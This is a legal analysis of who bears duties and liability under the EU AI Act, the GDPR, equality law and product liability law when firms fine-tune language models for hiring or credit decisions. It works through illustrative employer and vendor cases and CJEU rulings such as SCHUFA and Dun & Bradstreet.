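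| Before use | Assess conformity, sign a declaration, add the CE mark and register the system | Tell employees and their representatives if it will affect them at work |
| During use | Monitor performance, correct faults and report serious incidents | Follow the instructions, watch for problems and alert the provider |
| Applicants | Supply instructions that help the deployer explain the output | Tell applicants that it is using the system |

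The data duty is the one that tuning services don't perform for their customers. A provider must check the training records for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, such as a gap between the interview rates of older and younger applicants.

Looking for racial bias may require data on race, which EU data protection law restricts. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets providers process such sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Deployers have a similar permission. The company must first show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and it must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. Age isn't specially protected data, so the age comparison in the earlier example doesn't need this permission, although ordinary data protection rules still apply.

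Deployers that use a system to assess creditworthiness must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which considers who the system could harm and what the deployer would do about it. Public bodies and private firms providing public services have this duty too, but ordinary private employers don't. Lewis Silkin points out that the 2026 amendments relaxed the general duty to train staff in AI, but deployers of high-risk systems must still assign oversight to competent people.

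### Fines

Endal and colleagues note that fines for breaching the rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. An employer with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and a software vendor with a turnover of €8 million up to €240,000. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments extend the caps for smaller companies to some firms above the usual size limit, with fewer than 750 employees.

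A customer that becomes the provider has more duties to breach, but the maximum fine is the same for providers and deployers. Rejected applicants receive none of the money.

### The new timetable

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Commission had proposed linking the start to the availability of technical standards, according to Schnurr, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates.

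Orrick says systems on the EU market before 2 December 2027 will be subject to the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. The Commission's draft describes the test as significant changes in a system's design, which may differ slightly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the systems never change, and this may apply to social housing providers.

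For everyone else, the rule creates an incentive to leave a flawed model alone. An employer that tunes a hiring model in 2026 and never changes it may never have to meet the high-risk requirements. If it discovers in 2028 that the model disadvantages older applicants, retraining it to correct this could bring the system under the Act. Authorities could avoid this by not counting repairs that only reduce discrimination as changes that trigger the requirements, but the wording doesn't clearly allow this. Discrimination law applies to the old model throughout.

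The Commission has promised guidance on many of these questions. In May, it said it was preparing guidelines on Article 25, and the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists another document on substantial modification. Both were still forthcoming when Schnurr wrote in June, and neither appears to be available yet. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final classification guidelines by the end of 2026. Until the other two documents appear, companies that retrain purchased tools will have to rely on the Act's text and the vendor's assessment.

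### The provider in Cases A and B

In Case A, the employer is the provider. If it downloaded Llama 3.3 70B, it built a new system and put it into service for its own use. If it started from a general-purpose system on a cloud platform, it changed that system's purpose. As both provider and deployer, it must check the 20,000 records for bias, document the model, tell applicants about it and arrange human oversight once the rules apply to the system. Its recruiters currently never see the rejected applications, which would be hard to defend as oversight.

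In Case B, the vendor is the provider because it developed the screening tool and sells it under its own brand. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also covers providers based outside the EU if they place a system on the EU market. The employer is a deployer and must follow the vendor's instructions, inform applicants and give trained recruiters the power to overrule the tool. The employer would probably also become the provider if it retrained the tool on its own decisions in a way the vendor hadn't planned for, or started using it to choose staff for promotion.

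A lender that tuned the same model on past loan applications would be in the same position as the employer in Case A, and would also have to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. A private landlord that tuned it on past rental applications would be the provider of a high-risk system only if the model assesses whether applicants can or will pay.

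## What the EU AI Act still requires of the original model company

A customer that turns a general model into a hiring tool usually becomes the provider of that tool, but the company that made the model still has duties. Some apply to the model itself, whatever customers do with it. Others require the company, as a supplier, to help the customer meet the high-risk rules. For hiring and credit tools, the supplier duties start on 2 December 2027, along with the rest of the high-risk rules.

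### Documentation under Article 53

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that firms build on them. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model usually counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). Training Llama 3.3 70B took far more than that.

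Article 53 gives the maker of such a model four duties:

- keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office and national authorities can ask to see
- give documentation to firms that intend to build the model into their own systems
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

The second duty matters most to a firm building a hiring tool. The documentation for builders must help the firm understand what the model can and can't do, and comply with its own duties. The Act requires the file for the authorities to describe how the company looked for biases in its training data, but for the builders' file it requires only the data's type, origin and curation, and doesn't expressly mention bias. Teichmann compares the builders' documentation to a model card, a standard summary that can show how well a model performs for different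 groups of people. A model company could include such a breakdown, but the Act doesn't require it.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but companies whose models were already on the market, including Meta with Llama 3.3, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching these duties. A firm that builds on the model can complain to the AI Office.

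If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Its maker must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A bias that one model passes on to thousands of hiring tools may not count as a systemic risk, even though the definition includes foreseeable harm to fundamental rights that spreads through the companies using a model. The risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much smaller models have shown similar biases.

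A company that releases a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't owe either set of documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. It still needs the copyright policy and the public summary. Under the Commission's interpretation, a licence isn't open-source if it restricts companies above a certain number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, so Meta probably owes the documentation. OpenAI probably doesn't owe it for gpt-oss-20b, which is under the standard Apache 2.0 licence.

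### When tuning makes the customer provider of the model

The Act recognises that fine-tuning can produce a new model, but doesn't specify when the customer becomes its provider. The Commission's guidelines treat the customer as the provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is fine-tuning that uses more than a third of the computing used for the original training.

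For some large "dense" language models, which use all their parameters on every token as Llama 3.3 70B does, the guidelines give an approximate formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In Case A, the employer tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on a total of 60 million tokens over three passes. This takes about 6 × 70 billion × 60 million, or 2.5 × 10¹⁹, operations. The figure is probably lower with LoRA, the add-on technique.

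The employer also needs to know how many operations the original training used. Meta says it trained Llama 3.3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If a customer can't find or estimate this number, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead, which depends on whether the original model poses systemic risk.

| Original training | Customer becomes the model's provider above | Case A is lower by a factor of about |
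|---|---|---|
| Estimated at 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 83,000 |
| Unknown, model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 130,000 |
| Unknown, any other general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10²² | 1,300 |

An estimate based on Meta's reported processor time would be about twice the one in the first row, but the result would be the same. The employer has 20,000 hiring records and would need about 26 million of the same length to reach even the lowest threshold. It can therefore be the provider of the high-risk hiring system without being the provider of the model inside it. Meta remains responsible for the model's documentation and copyright policy.

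A customer that crossed the threshold would have to document only its own changes and training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the customer would also take on the duties for systemic-risk models and have to notify the Commission within two weeks. Keeping the model in-house wouldn't exempt the customer, because the Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally in ways that affect the rights of people in the EU.

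When a customer tunes a model through the model company's own service, the Commission decides case by case who modified it, and its guidelines treat control of the weights as an important factor. OpenAI keeps the weights on its own machines, so an authority might decide that OpenAI made the change. OpenAI would then have to keep its documentation up to date for models that it trained on its customers' data. If a model's maker has clearly ruled out its use in the EU, a firm that builds the model into a system and sells that system there becomes the model's provider, however little it trained the model.

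The guidelines don't bind the courts, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They also don't apply to liability law, so a customer far below the threshold may still have to compensate a rejected applicant.

### Whether computing is the right measure

The Commission chose computing as the measure partly because companies can estimate it before they start. A relative threshold also treats large and small models alike, since training a larger model on the same data takes more computing. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications would currently meet the threshold and expects it to matter more as customers use more computing.

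The one-third computing threshold has a weakness, because a small amount of training can change a model's decisions a great deal. In the experiments on narrow tuning, training on 1,000 or fewer examples changed models' answers about social groups. An employer could double the gap between older and younger applicants with far less than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

A customer that fine-tunes a model for hiring or credit decisions is already the provider of a high-risk system and must check its data for bias. That duty doesn't cover uses that aren't on the high-risk list. A landlord who tunes a model to sort enquiries by how promising they sound may be neither the provider of a high-risk system nor the provider of a new model. The Act then requires almost nothing of the landlord, and the model company's documentation covers only the original model.

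Teichmann says it is unclear when a fine-tuner becomes a provider and calls for urgent guidance. He suggests looking at how much the model's behaviour has changed, or whether the customer has given it a high-risk use. But he treats two questions as one. Whether the customer needs a conformity assessment depends on the system's purpose, which Article 25(1) already covers. The customer becomes the model's provider if it changes the model enough, and the Commission had published a computing-based test for that almost a year before his article appeared. His behavioural criterion would cover cases that the Commission's test misses, but a customer couldn't apply it until after training and testing the model.

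Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, want Parliament and the Council to specify in the Act itself when a company becomes the provider of someone else's model, because companies can't rely on guidelines in court. Their study, supported by the German AI Association, calls for an "Article 25 for GPAI" (general-purpose AI). A company could become the provider by putting its own name on the model or by modifying it substantially. The one-third test would remain a useful indicator. Below that level, customers could still have to check whether tuning had made the model materially riskier, for example because the data was biased.

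This kind of check would apply to the landlord and would have caught the biased hiring records. But a firm tuning a model to sort invoices would also have to do it. Limiting the check to models that affect decisions about people would avoid most of that burden.

### What the first provider of a system must hand over

Article 25 also covers customers that turn a finished AI system, such as a general assistant, into a high-risk one. Under Article 25(2), the company that first sold the system stops being the provider of the changed version, but it must work closely with the new provider and supply the information, technical access and other help the new provider needs to comply.

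The 2024 text left this help largely undefined. The European Commission's consolidated version, which includes the 2026 amendments, now lists three things that the first provider must supply where relevant:

- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess whether the system meets the provider's requirements
- information about the system's known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

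The last of these could help an employer find the source of discrimination by letting the employer run the same matched applications through the original assistant and the tuned one. The first provider can still protect its trade secrets, so the employer shouldn't expect to receive source code or weights.

The first provider doesn't have to give any of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The 2024 text exempted such a provider from handing over documentation, and the 2026 text clarifies that it doesn't have to cooperate either. A usage policy that allows hiring decisions with human review would hardly count as a clear exclusion.

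This exception is awkwardly drafted because it sets aside the whole paragraph, including the sentence that ends the first provider's role. Under a literal reading, a company that banned high-risk use would remain a provider of the system its customer had changed in breach of the ban. Lawmakers can't have intended that, and the rest of the sentence refers only to cooperation and documentation.

### Companies that supply only a model

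Article 25(2) applies to a company that placed an "AI system" on the market, and downloadable weights aren't a system. Hacker and colleagues trace this omission to the Act's drafting. Parliament had proposed a duty to cooperate for companies whose foundation models went directly into high-risk systems, but it disappeared when negotiators moved those models into a separate chapter. As a result, a small firm can have all the duties of a high-risk provider without a right under Article 25(2) to the model company's help.

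The 2026 amendments left this gap open. Parliament's final text, printed in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026), rewrites both Article 25(2) and Article 25(4) but adds the words "AI model" only to Article 25(4). A court would be hard to persuade that leaving them out of Article 25(2) was an oversight.

Article 25(2) entitles a customer to documentation and test access if it bought an AI system, but not if it bought access to a bare model. A customer whose API service includes tools, filters and an interface can argue that it bought a system. A model company that wants to avoid this duty therefore has a reason to describe its API as access to a model, though it will still owe the Article 53 documentation.

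### The written agreement under Article 25(4)

Article 25(4) covers a wider group of suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies something used in it must specify, in a written agreement, the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act.

The 2024 text listed AI systems, tools, services, components and processes. Most readers already took "components" to include models, because the exemption for open-source suppliers expressly excluded general-purpose models. Adding "AI model" to the list removed any remaining doubt.

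| Subject | 2024 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who must help under Article 25(2) | The first provider of an AI system | The same |
| What it must supply | Necessary information, reasonably expected access and other assistance | The same, with documentation, failure modes and targeted access listed |
| Who must make an agreement under Article 25(4) | Suppliers of systems, tools, services, components and processes | The same, and suppliers of AI models |
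| Fines for breaching either paragraph | Not on the Act's list of fines | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

Suppliers can't opt out of Article 25(4) by banning high-risk use, and it also applies to general-purpose models under open-source licences. For example, OpenAI probably doesn't have to write documentation about gpt-oss-20b for builders under Article 53, but if an employer uses the model for hiring, Article 25(4) appears to require OpenAI to agree in writing on what information it will provide.

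### What the new fines change

Hacker and colleagues criticised the 2024 version of Article 25(4) because it required companies only to make an agreement. If a model company then withheld the promised information, the customer would have to sue for breach of contract, often abroad. Large model companies also have the bargaining power to offer poor terms or refuse to sign. They proposed extending Article 25(2) to models, specifying the help that model companies owe, and making breaches of the duties subject to fines.

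The amendments adopted much of what the study proposed. The items listed in Article 25(2) closely resemble the study's, although they leave out its proposal that model companies share information about training data that is relevant to bias. The fines now cover both paragraphs. But the main criticism still applies, because Article 25(2) doesn't extend to companies that supply only a model.

The fines on model companies have only partly improved the customer's position. A company that refuses to make any agreement now risks a fine. An agreement that promises nothing useful should also be a breach, because Article 25(4) requires the agreement to specify what the customer needs to comply. But if the terms are adequate and the model company ignores them, the customer may still have only a contract claim. The customer can also complain to the AI Office about missing Article 53 documentation, which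 gives it more leverage than the study suggests, at least for models that aren't open-source.

Both sides must make an agreement, so a customer that doesn't try to get one could also be fined. The new provision refers to "providers and operators", terms that include the maker of a general-purpose model but probably not a firm that only sells training data.

When the same company makes both an AI system and the model inside it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office generally enforces the rules for that system. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make the company obey its orders. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion a year, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day.

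### How far the agreement should reach

A model company may have thousands of customers it has never spoken to. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) thinks that Article 25(4) should apply only if the supplier and the provider have a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. Otherwise, duties designed for high-risk systems could spread to ordinary digital services, such as a search engine that an AI agent consults while running. Suppliers facing unclear or excessive demands might also stop selling to firms in high-risk fields, including medicine.

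He would let suppliers prohibit high-risk use in their terms, as Article 25(2) does. A ban wouldn't protect a supplier that had a contract concerning the hiring tool and had either advertised its product for hiring or otherwise known of and accepted that use. Microsoft, a supporter of the CERRE series, hosts other companies' models and would probably have to provide this kind of help itself.

Schnurr's rule is hard to reconcile with the text on models, though it makes sense for the search engine. Lawmakers kept general-purpose models within Article 25(4) even when the maker gives them away under an open licence, and such a maker rarely has a contract about a particular hiring tool. The adopted amendments contain neither his contract condition nor his opt-out. Under his approach, a company that publishes open weights and says nothing about hiring would often owe the employer no agreement.

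Schnurr's proposal for passing on information is more persuasive. Article 25(4) mentions only agreements between the provider and each supplier, but an employer that uses a model through a cloud platform may have no practical way to negotiate with the model's maker. Schnurr would have the employer ask the cloud company, which would then ask the maker. These requests would follow existing contracts. But the Act doesn't clearly oblige the maker to answer the cloud company, so he wants the AI Office to explain how far up the supply chain the duties extend.

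He also sets limits on what a provider can ask for. Each request should relate to a specific duty under the Act, and the more a component affects the system's risks, the more its supplier should have to explain. For a tuned hiring model, this would justify asking for a good deal, including:

- the type and general content of the original training data
- the results of any bias assessments
- how performance varies between contexts
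- serious incidents in other systems that use the same model

The last item is particularly useful because no single customer can collect it. If ten employers each find that their model marks down applicants with employment gaps, each may blame its own records, but the model company could see that all ten models were built on the same base model.

Schnurr suggests publishing general information, sharing sensitive details under confidentiality agreements and sending the most sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted third party. He acknowledges that Article 25(4) currently provides no basis for sending it to a regulator instead of the customer. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, which could at least spare small customers from drafting their own.

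### A record of the original model

Hacker and colleagues also propose a voluntary repository where model companies would deposit the original versions of their models. After a harmful decision, the customer could compare the tuned model with the original to show which one caused the problem. If the model company hadn't deposited its model, courts could presume that the original was defective and that the company was at fault. The company could rebut this with verified documentation or a demonstration to a neutral third party.

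A deposited copy would help most when a company has withdrawn a model, because it would preserve the evidence. An employer that tuned GPT-4.1 may be unable to test the base model after January 2027, and a right to targeted access is of little use if the first provider no longer has the model.

However, the proposed presumption is severe. A model company could be presumed at fault for all of the discrimination merely because it hadn't joined a voluntary scheme, even if the employer's records caused most of it, as in the invented age test. Requiring companies to keep old versions available for testing for several years would solve much of the problem without shifting the burden of proof.

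Teichmann would settle such disputes by holding responsible whoever controls the relevant part of the model and can fix it. The model company should deal with bias in the original weights, and the employer with bias from its own records. He also thinks a small firm tuning an open model might reasonably have to document the model's limits and test its narrower use, but not repair the base model. This division is fair, but the customer needs access to the original model and information about it to tell where a bias came from.

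### The model company in Cases A and B

If the employer in Case A downloads Llama 3.3 70B, Meta must give it documentation under Article 53 by August 2027. Meta doesn't have to provide the cooperation in Article 25(2), because it supplied only a model. From December 2027, Article 25(4) appears to require a written agreement between the two, and Meta's general licence may not be specific enough to count as one. The employer can already test the original weights on its own machines, so it mainly needs information from Meta about the training data and known biases. If the employer uses a cloud company to run the model, it needs an agreement with that company too. An employer whose tool is exempt from the high-risk rules because it was already in use before December 2027 would probably have no right to this help.

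In Case B, the vendor can ask Meta for documentation and an agreement. The employer that bought the tool is only a deployer, so Article 25 gives it no claim against Meta, and it depends on what the vendor obtains and passes on. If the employer retrains the tool extensively enough to become its provider, the vendor must give it the documentation, information on failure modes and test access listed in Article 25(2). The vendor probably couldn't avoid this duty with a ban in its contract, because the exception is for companies that forbid customers to turn a system into a high-risk one, and the screening tool was already high-risk when the vendor sold it.

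## Claims by rejected applicants under European law

People rejected by an AI system can complain to a national authority about a breach of the EU AI Act, but the Act gives them no general right to damages. Lawyers disagree about whether national courts can award damages by treating the Act's duties as rules that protect applicants. Consumer organisations can bring collective actions over breaches, which could help people refused by banks but probably not job applicants, who aren't acting as consumers. Most claims for money therefore depend on other laws, mainly on data protection and equality.

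### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The regulation's preamble gives automatic refusals of online credit applications and online recruiting without human intervention as examples. A company may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An applicant who needs the job can hardly consent freely, so most employers will have to argue that the automated decision is necessary for a contract. In guidelines revised in 2018, data protection authorities accept this argument where tens of thousands of people apply for one post. An employer with 200 applications would find it harder to make, because a recruiter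 could read them all.

Firms used to argue that Article 22 of the GDPR didn't apply to them if they only supplied a score and someone else made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency that predicts how likely people are to repay, took this position in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case decided by the EU's Court of Justice. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.

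The Court held that producing the score was itself a decision under Article 22. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score played a "determining role". The Court also reasoned that applicants would be less protected if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA wouldn't have owed OQ an explanation, and the bank generally couldn't have given one, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies, even if the person never objects.

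The result depends on a finding of fact about what banks do (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The Court set no percentage threshold. Suppose recruiters review the 7,600 applications that the tuned model rejected in the earlier example. If they reinstate 38 (0.5%), the model's output is probably decisive, and if they reinstate 1,520 (20%), it is probably closer to advice. A low reinstatement rate isn't conclusive, because a careful recruiter may agree with the model, so a court should also ask whether the recruiters opened the files and how long they spent on them.

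### What the ruling means for each company

Boardman concludes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR falls on the credit agency as well as the lender. Whether it also falls on a hiring vendor depends on whether the vendor is a controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, or a processor, which handles the data on a controller's behalf. SCHUFA was a controller because it scored people for its own business.

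| Company | Its role when the model assesses an applicant | Likely position under Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Employer or lender running its own tuned model | Controller | Takes the decision itself |
| Vendor scoring applicants only on the employer's instructions | Processor | The employer answers for the score |
| Vendor that keeps profiles or scores people for its own purposes | Controller | The score can be a decision, as in SCHUFA |
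| Cloud or model company running the model for a customer | Usually a processor | The customer answers for the output |
| Model company whose weights the customer downloaded | None | Outside Article 22 |

The vendor's position is the least certain. It was a controller when it tuned the model on earlier clients' records, because it did so for its own product. When it scores a new applicant for an employer, it may be a processor. There is then a fair argument for not holding it responsible, because the GDPR requires a processor's contract to oblige it to help the controller answer applicants' requests, which narrows the gap in protection that concerned the Court. If the vendor reuses the applications to improve its tool, it looks more like SCHUFA. Its legal position then depends on how heavily its customers rely on the score, which could be a decision at one employer and only advice at another.

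The reasoning does not come close to covering the model company. SCHUFA produced a score about OQ, but a company that publishes weights produces nothing about any particular applicant and never receives her data.

An employer that tunes a model on 20,000 old applications may also face claims from some of those earlier applicants. They applied to get a job, and the GDPR forbids using personal data in ways that are incompatible with the purpose for which the company collected it. The employer needs a legal basis for tuning the model on their applications.

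### The right to an explanation

Where Article 22 applies, the applicant can ask the controller for "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase the CJEU interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The firm told her it had given certain social and demographic details equal weight, but the information it gave her suggested she was creditworthy.

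The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because she couldn't readily understand either. A company can't avoid the duty by saying its system is complicated.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This suits a tuned language model, because the employer can rerun the rejected application with one detail changed at a time, such as adding a forklift licence, filling a gap in employment or moving the graduation year. It would be useful to tell the applicant, for example, that having the licence would have changed "reject" to "interview". If moving the graduation year changes the result, that is evidence of age discrimination, and an explanation that omits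 it would be incomplete.

Asking the model afterwards to explain a decision is worse, because the text it generates may not reflect what produced that decision. The employer should run these tests when it rejects applicants and keep the results, because the tuned model may no longer be running when a request arrives.

A controller cannot refuse an applicant's request for information outright by citing trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes these proceedings as closed.

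Article 86 of the AI Act separately lets applicants ask the deployer of a high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must significantly affect the applicant, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers decisions that a person makes based on the system's output, so it can help applicants whose cases fall outside Article 22 because of genuine human review. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, and it doesn't provide compensation. Applicants can hardly rely on it before the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

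Tenants may get little from Article 86, because a landlord who only buys a score doesn't appear to be a deployer. The SCHUFA ruling may help them more. If landlords almost always follow a tenant-screening agency's score, a refused tenant could ask the agency itself for an explanation.

### Compensation under the GDPR

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for financial and non-financial damage caused by a breach of the regulation. The EU Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that a breach alone isn't enough, though the damage doesn't have to reach any level of seriousness. *Quirin Privatbank* (2025) concerned a bank that sent a message about a job applicant's salary request to the wrong person. The Court accepted that worry and annoyance can count as damage if the claimant proves them.

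Lost earnings are much harder to recover. Article 22 governs how a company decides, so an employer can reply that a recruiter would have rejected the same person. In the hypothetical age test, the model advanced 180 of 1,000 older applicants and would have advanced 300 at the younger group's rate. If the bias never helped an older applicant, 120 of the 820 it rejected, or about 15%, lost an interview because of it. If one interview in ten leads to a job paying €36,000 a year, the average rejected older applicant lost about €530 in expected pay over a year. Some national courts award damages for a lost chance, but others would award nothing because the applicant would, more likely than not, have missed out on the job anyway.

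When two controllers, or a controller and a processor, are involved in the same processing and both are responsible for the damage, Article 82(4) of the GDPR makes each liable for all of it. An applicant awarded €3,000 could collect the full amount from the employer, which could then recover the vendor's share from the vendor. A processor is liable only if it broke the GDPR's rules for processors or ignored the controller's lawful instructions. A controller is not liable if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. The applicant doesn't have to work out which company did what, but can't use these rules against a model company that took no part in the processing.

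### Proposals to amend the GDPR

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which a company may make automated decisions. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the proposal as a move away from the current general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit. The employer with 200 applications would find it easier to argue necessity, but would still have to offer human intervention on request.

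The EU's member states have resisted part of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. A later draft from May, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restores the wording that gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But it still appears to let a company automate a contract decision that a human could have taken, the part that matters most to employers and lenders.

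Member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's article on that position, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, focuses on personal data, AI training and cookies, and doesn't mention Article 22. In Parliament, a joint committee draft from June largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, counts more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to adopt its position in February. The two sides can negotiate only after that, and Article 22 remains unchanged until they finish.

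Two other proposed changes could affect applicants. Rudl reports that member states want to let companies train AI on personal data where they have a legitimate interest, subject to a right to object, which would make it easier to tune a model on old applications. The Commission also wants to let companies refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. A company could use that rule to refuse a rejected applicant who is looking for evidence of discrimination. The May draft would make refusal harder, because the company would have to show an abusive intention.

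### Equality claims

Equality law applies to the result of a decision as well as the procedure, so it is the stronger basis for a claim against an employer. Whether EU law covers a claim depends on the ground of discrimination and what the person applied for.

| Ground | Jobs | Loans | Rented homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes, if offered to the public |
| Sex | Yes | Yes | Yes, if offered to the public |
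| Age, disability, religion or sexual orientation | Yes | Consumer credit, since 20 November 2026; otherwise national law | National law only |

A 2023 EU directive on consumer credit, which doesn't cover mortgages, entitles borrowers to an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically. US law similarly requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal.

EU law calls disparate impact "indirect discrimination". It occurs when a neutral-looking criterion or practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer shows that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Finding capable staff is a legitimate aim, but a tuned model's accuracy at predicting recruiters' decisions is poor evidence that it selects people who can do the job.

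If the model relies on something closely tied to the protected characteristic, the discrimination may be direct, which is much harder to justify. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had mounted meters more than six metres high in a mainly Roma district but at reading height elsewhere. The Court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had done it for reasons related to ethnic origin. A model that marks down certain neighbourhoods has no reasons in that sense, so courts will probably find indirect discrimination easier to apply.

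The applicant first has to establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer must then prove that there was none. The first step is the difficult one for a rejected applicant. In *Meister* (2012), an engineer born in Russia wanted to know whom a German company had hired instead of her. The Court held that she had no right to the information, but that a national court could consider the company's refusal to disclose anything. In *Danfoss* (1989), women earned less on average under a pay system that nobody outside management could understand, and the Court required the employer to prove that the system was fair.

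Under those rulings, an employer that cannot explain its tuned model, and whose results differ between groups, should have to justify those results. Applicants also have a right to an explanation, which the engineer in *Meister* lacked. But it covers only the applicant's own data, which can't reveal a gap between groups. Public equality bodies are better placed to investigate such gaps. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the authorities that protect fundamental rights can also ask for the documentation that the Act requires.

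The Court held in *Dekker* (1990) that an employer's liability doesn't depend on fault, so it is no defence that a vendor trained the model or that nobody intended to discriminate. The applicant also needn't prove that she would have got the job. In *Draehmpaehl* (1997), the Court let Germany limit compensation to three months' pay for applicants who would not have got the job even without discrimination, but required the employer to prove this. For the €36,000 job, the limit would be €9,000, while the lost chance was worth €530.

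Vendors are harder to hold liable. Germany's Federal Labour Court held in 2014 that a rejected applicant could claim this compensation only from the employer, not from the recruitment firm it had used. German courts would probably reject such claims against software vendors too, since vendors are further from the decision than recruitment firms.

### Why product liability rarely helps

The new Product Liability Directive seems at first to allow claims against the vendor and the model company. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and claimants don't have to prove carelessness. The maker of a defective component, which could include a model company, can also be liable.

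The directive also treats a company as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then sells it or puts it into use. Fine-tuning a general assistant for hiring could count as a substantial modification. A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it didn't change, but that would be hard with a tuned model, because the weights added in tuning and the original weights produce each answer together.

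The obstacle is Article 6, which lists the only kinds of damage that create liability:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health
- damage to property, other than the product itself and property that people use only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work

The directive's list of compensable damage doesn't include a lost salary, a refused loan or a higher rent. Its preamble states that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination don't by themselves trigger liability under the directive. Member states can't add these harms when they implement it, because national rules must not diverge from it. Rejected applicants can still bring claims under other laws.

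An applicant could still claim for an illness caused by a rejection, such as clinical depression, and for the earnings she lost because of it. She would have to prove that the tool was unsafe and that the rejection made her ill, and few people could prove both.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people who sue over harm from AI under national fault-based law, and gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused the system's output. It would not have created a new kind of damages.

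In Case B, an applicant might have shown that the vendor never checked its training records for bias, a check the AI Act requires. If the rejection was reasonably likely to have resulted from that failure, the court could have presumed that it did, and the vendor would have had to prove otherwise. The presumption wouldn't have applied if the vendor showed that the applicant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself.

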